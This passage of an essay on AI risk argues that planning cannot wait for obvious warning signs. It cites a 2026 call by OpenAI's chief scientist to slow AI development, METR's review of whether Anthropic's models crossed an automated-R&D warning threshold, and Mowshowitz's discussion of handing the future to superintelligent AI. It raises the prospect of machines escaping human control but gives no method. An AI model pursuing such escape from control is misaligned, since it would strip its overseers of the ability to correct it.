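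That defense no longer works. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules, Fortune reported. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. If outside experts with unusual access can't be sure whether a company has crossed its own warning threshold, it isn't safe to wait for an obvious sign before planning.

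People have also left some of the planning very late. In December 2026, Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, was glad that people were "at long last" discussing what to do if they built a superintelligence that shared human aims. Many of them said they did not want to hand the future over to AI, but he thought every known alternative looked even worse once such a machine existed. If Thorstad's arguments are right, people would have more time to find a better alternative. They would still need to look for one, because a machine could be very hard to control without being a thousand times more intelligent than people.
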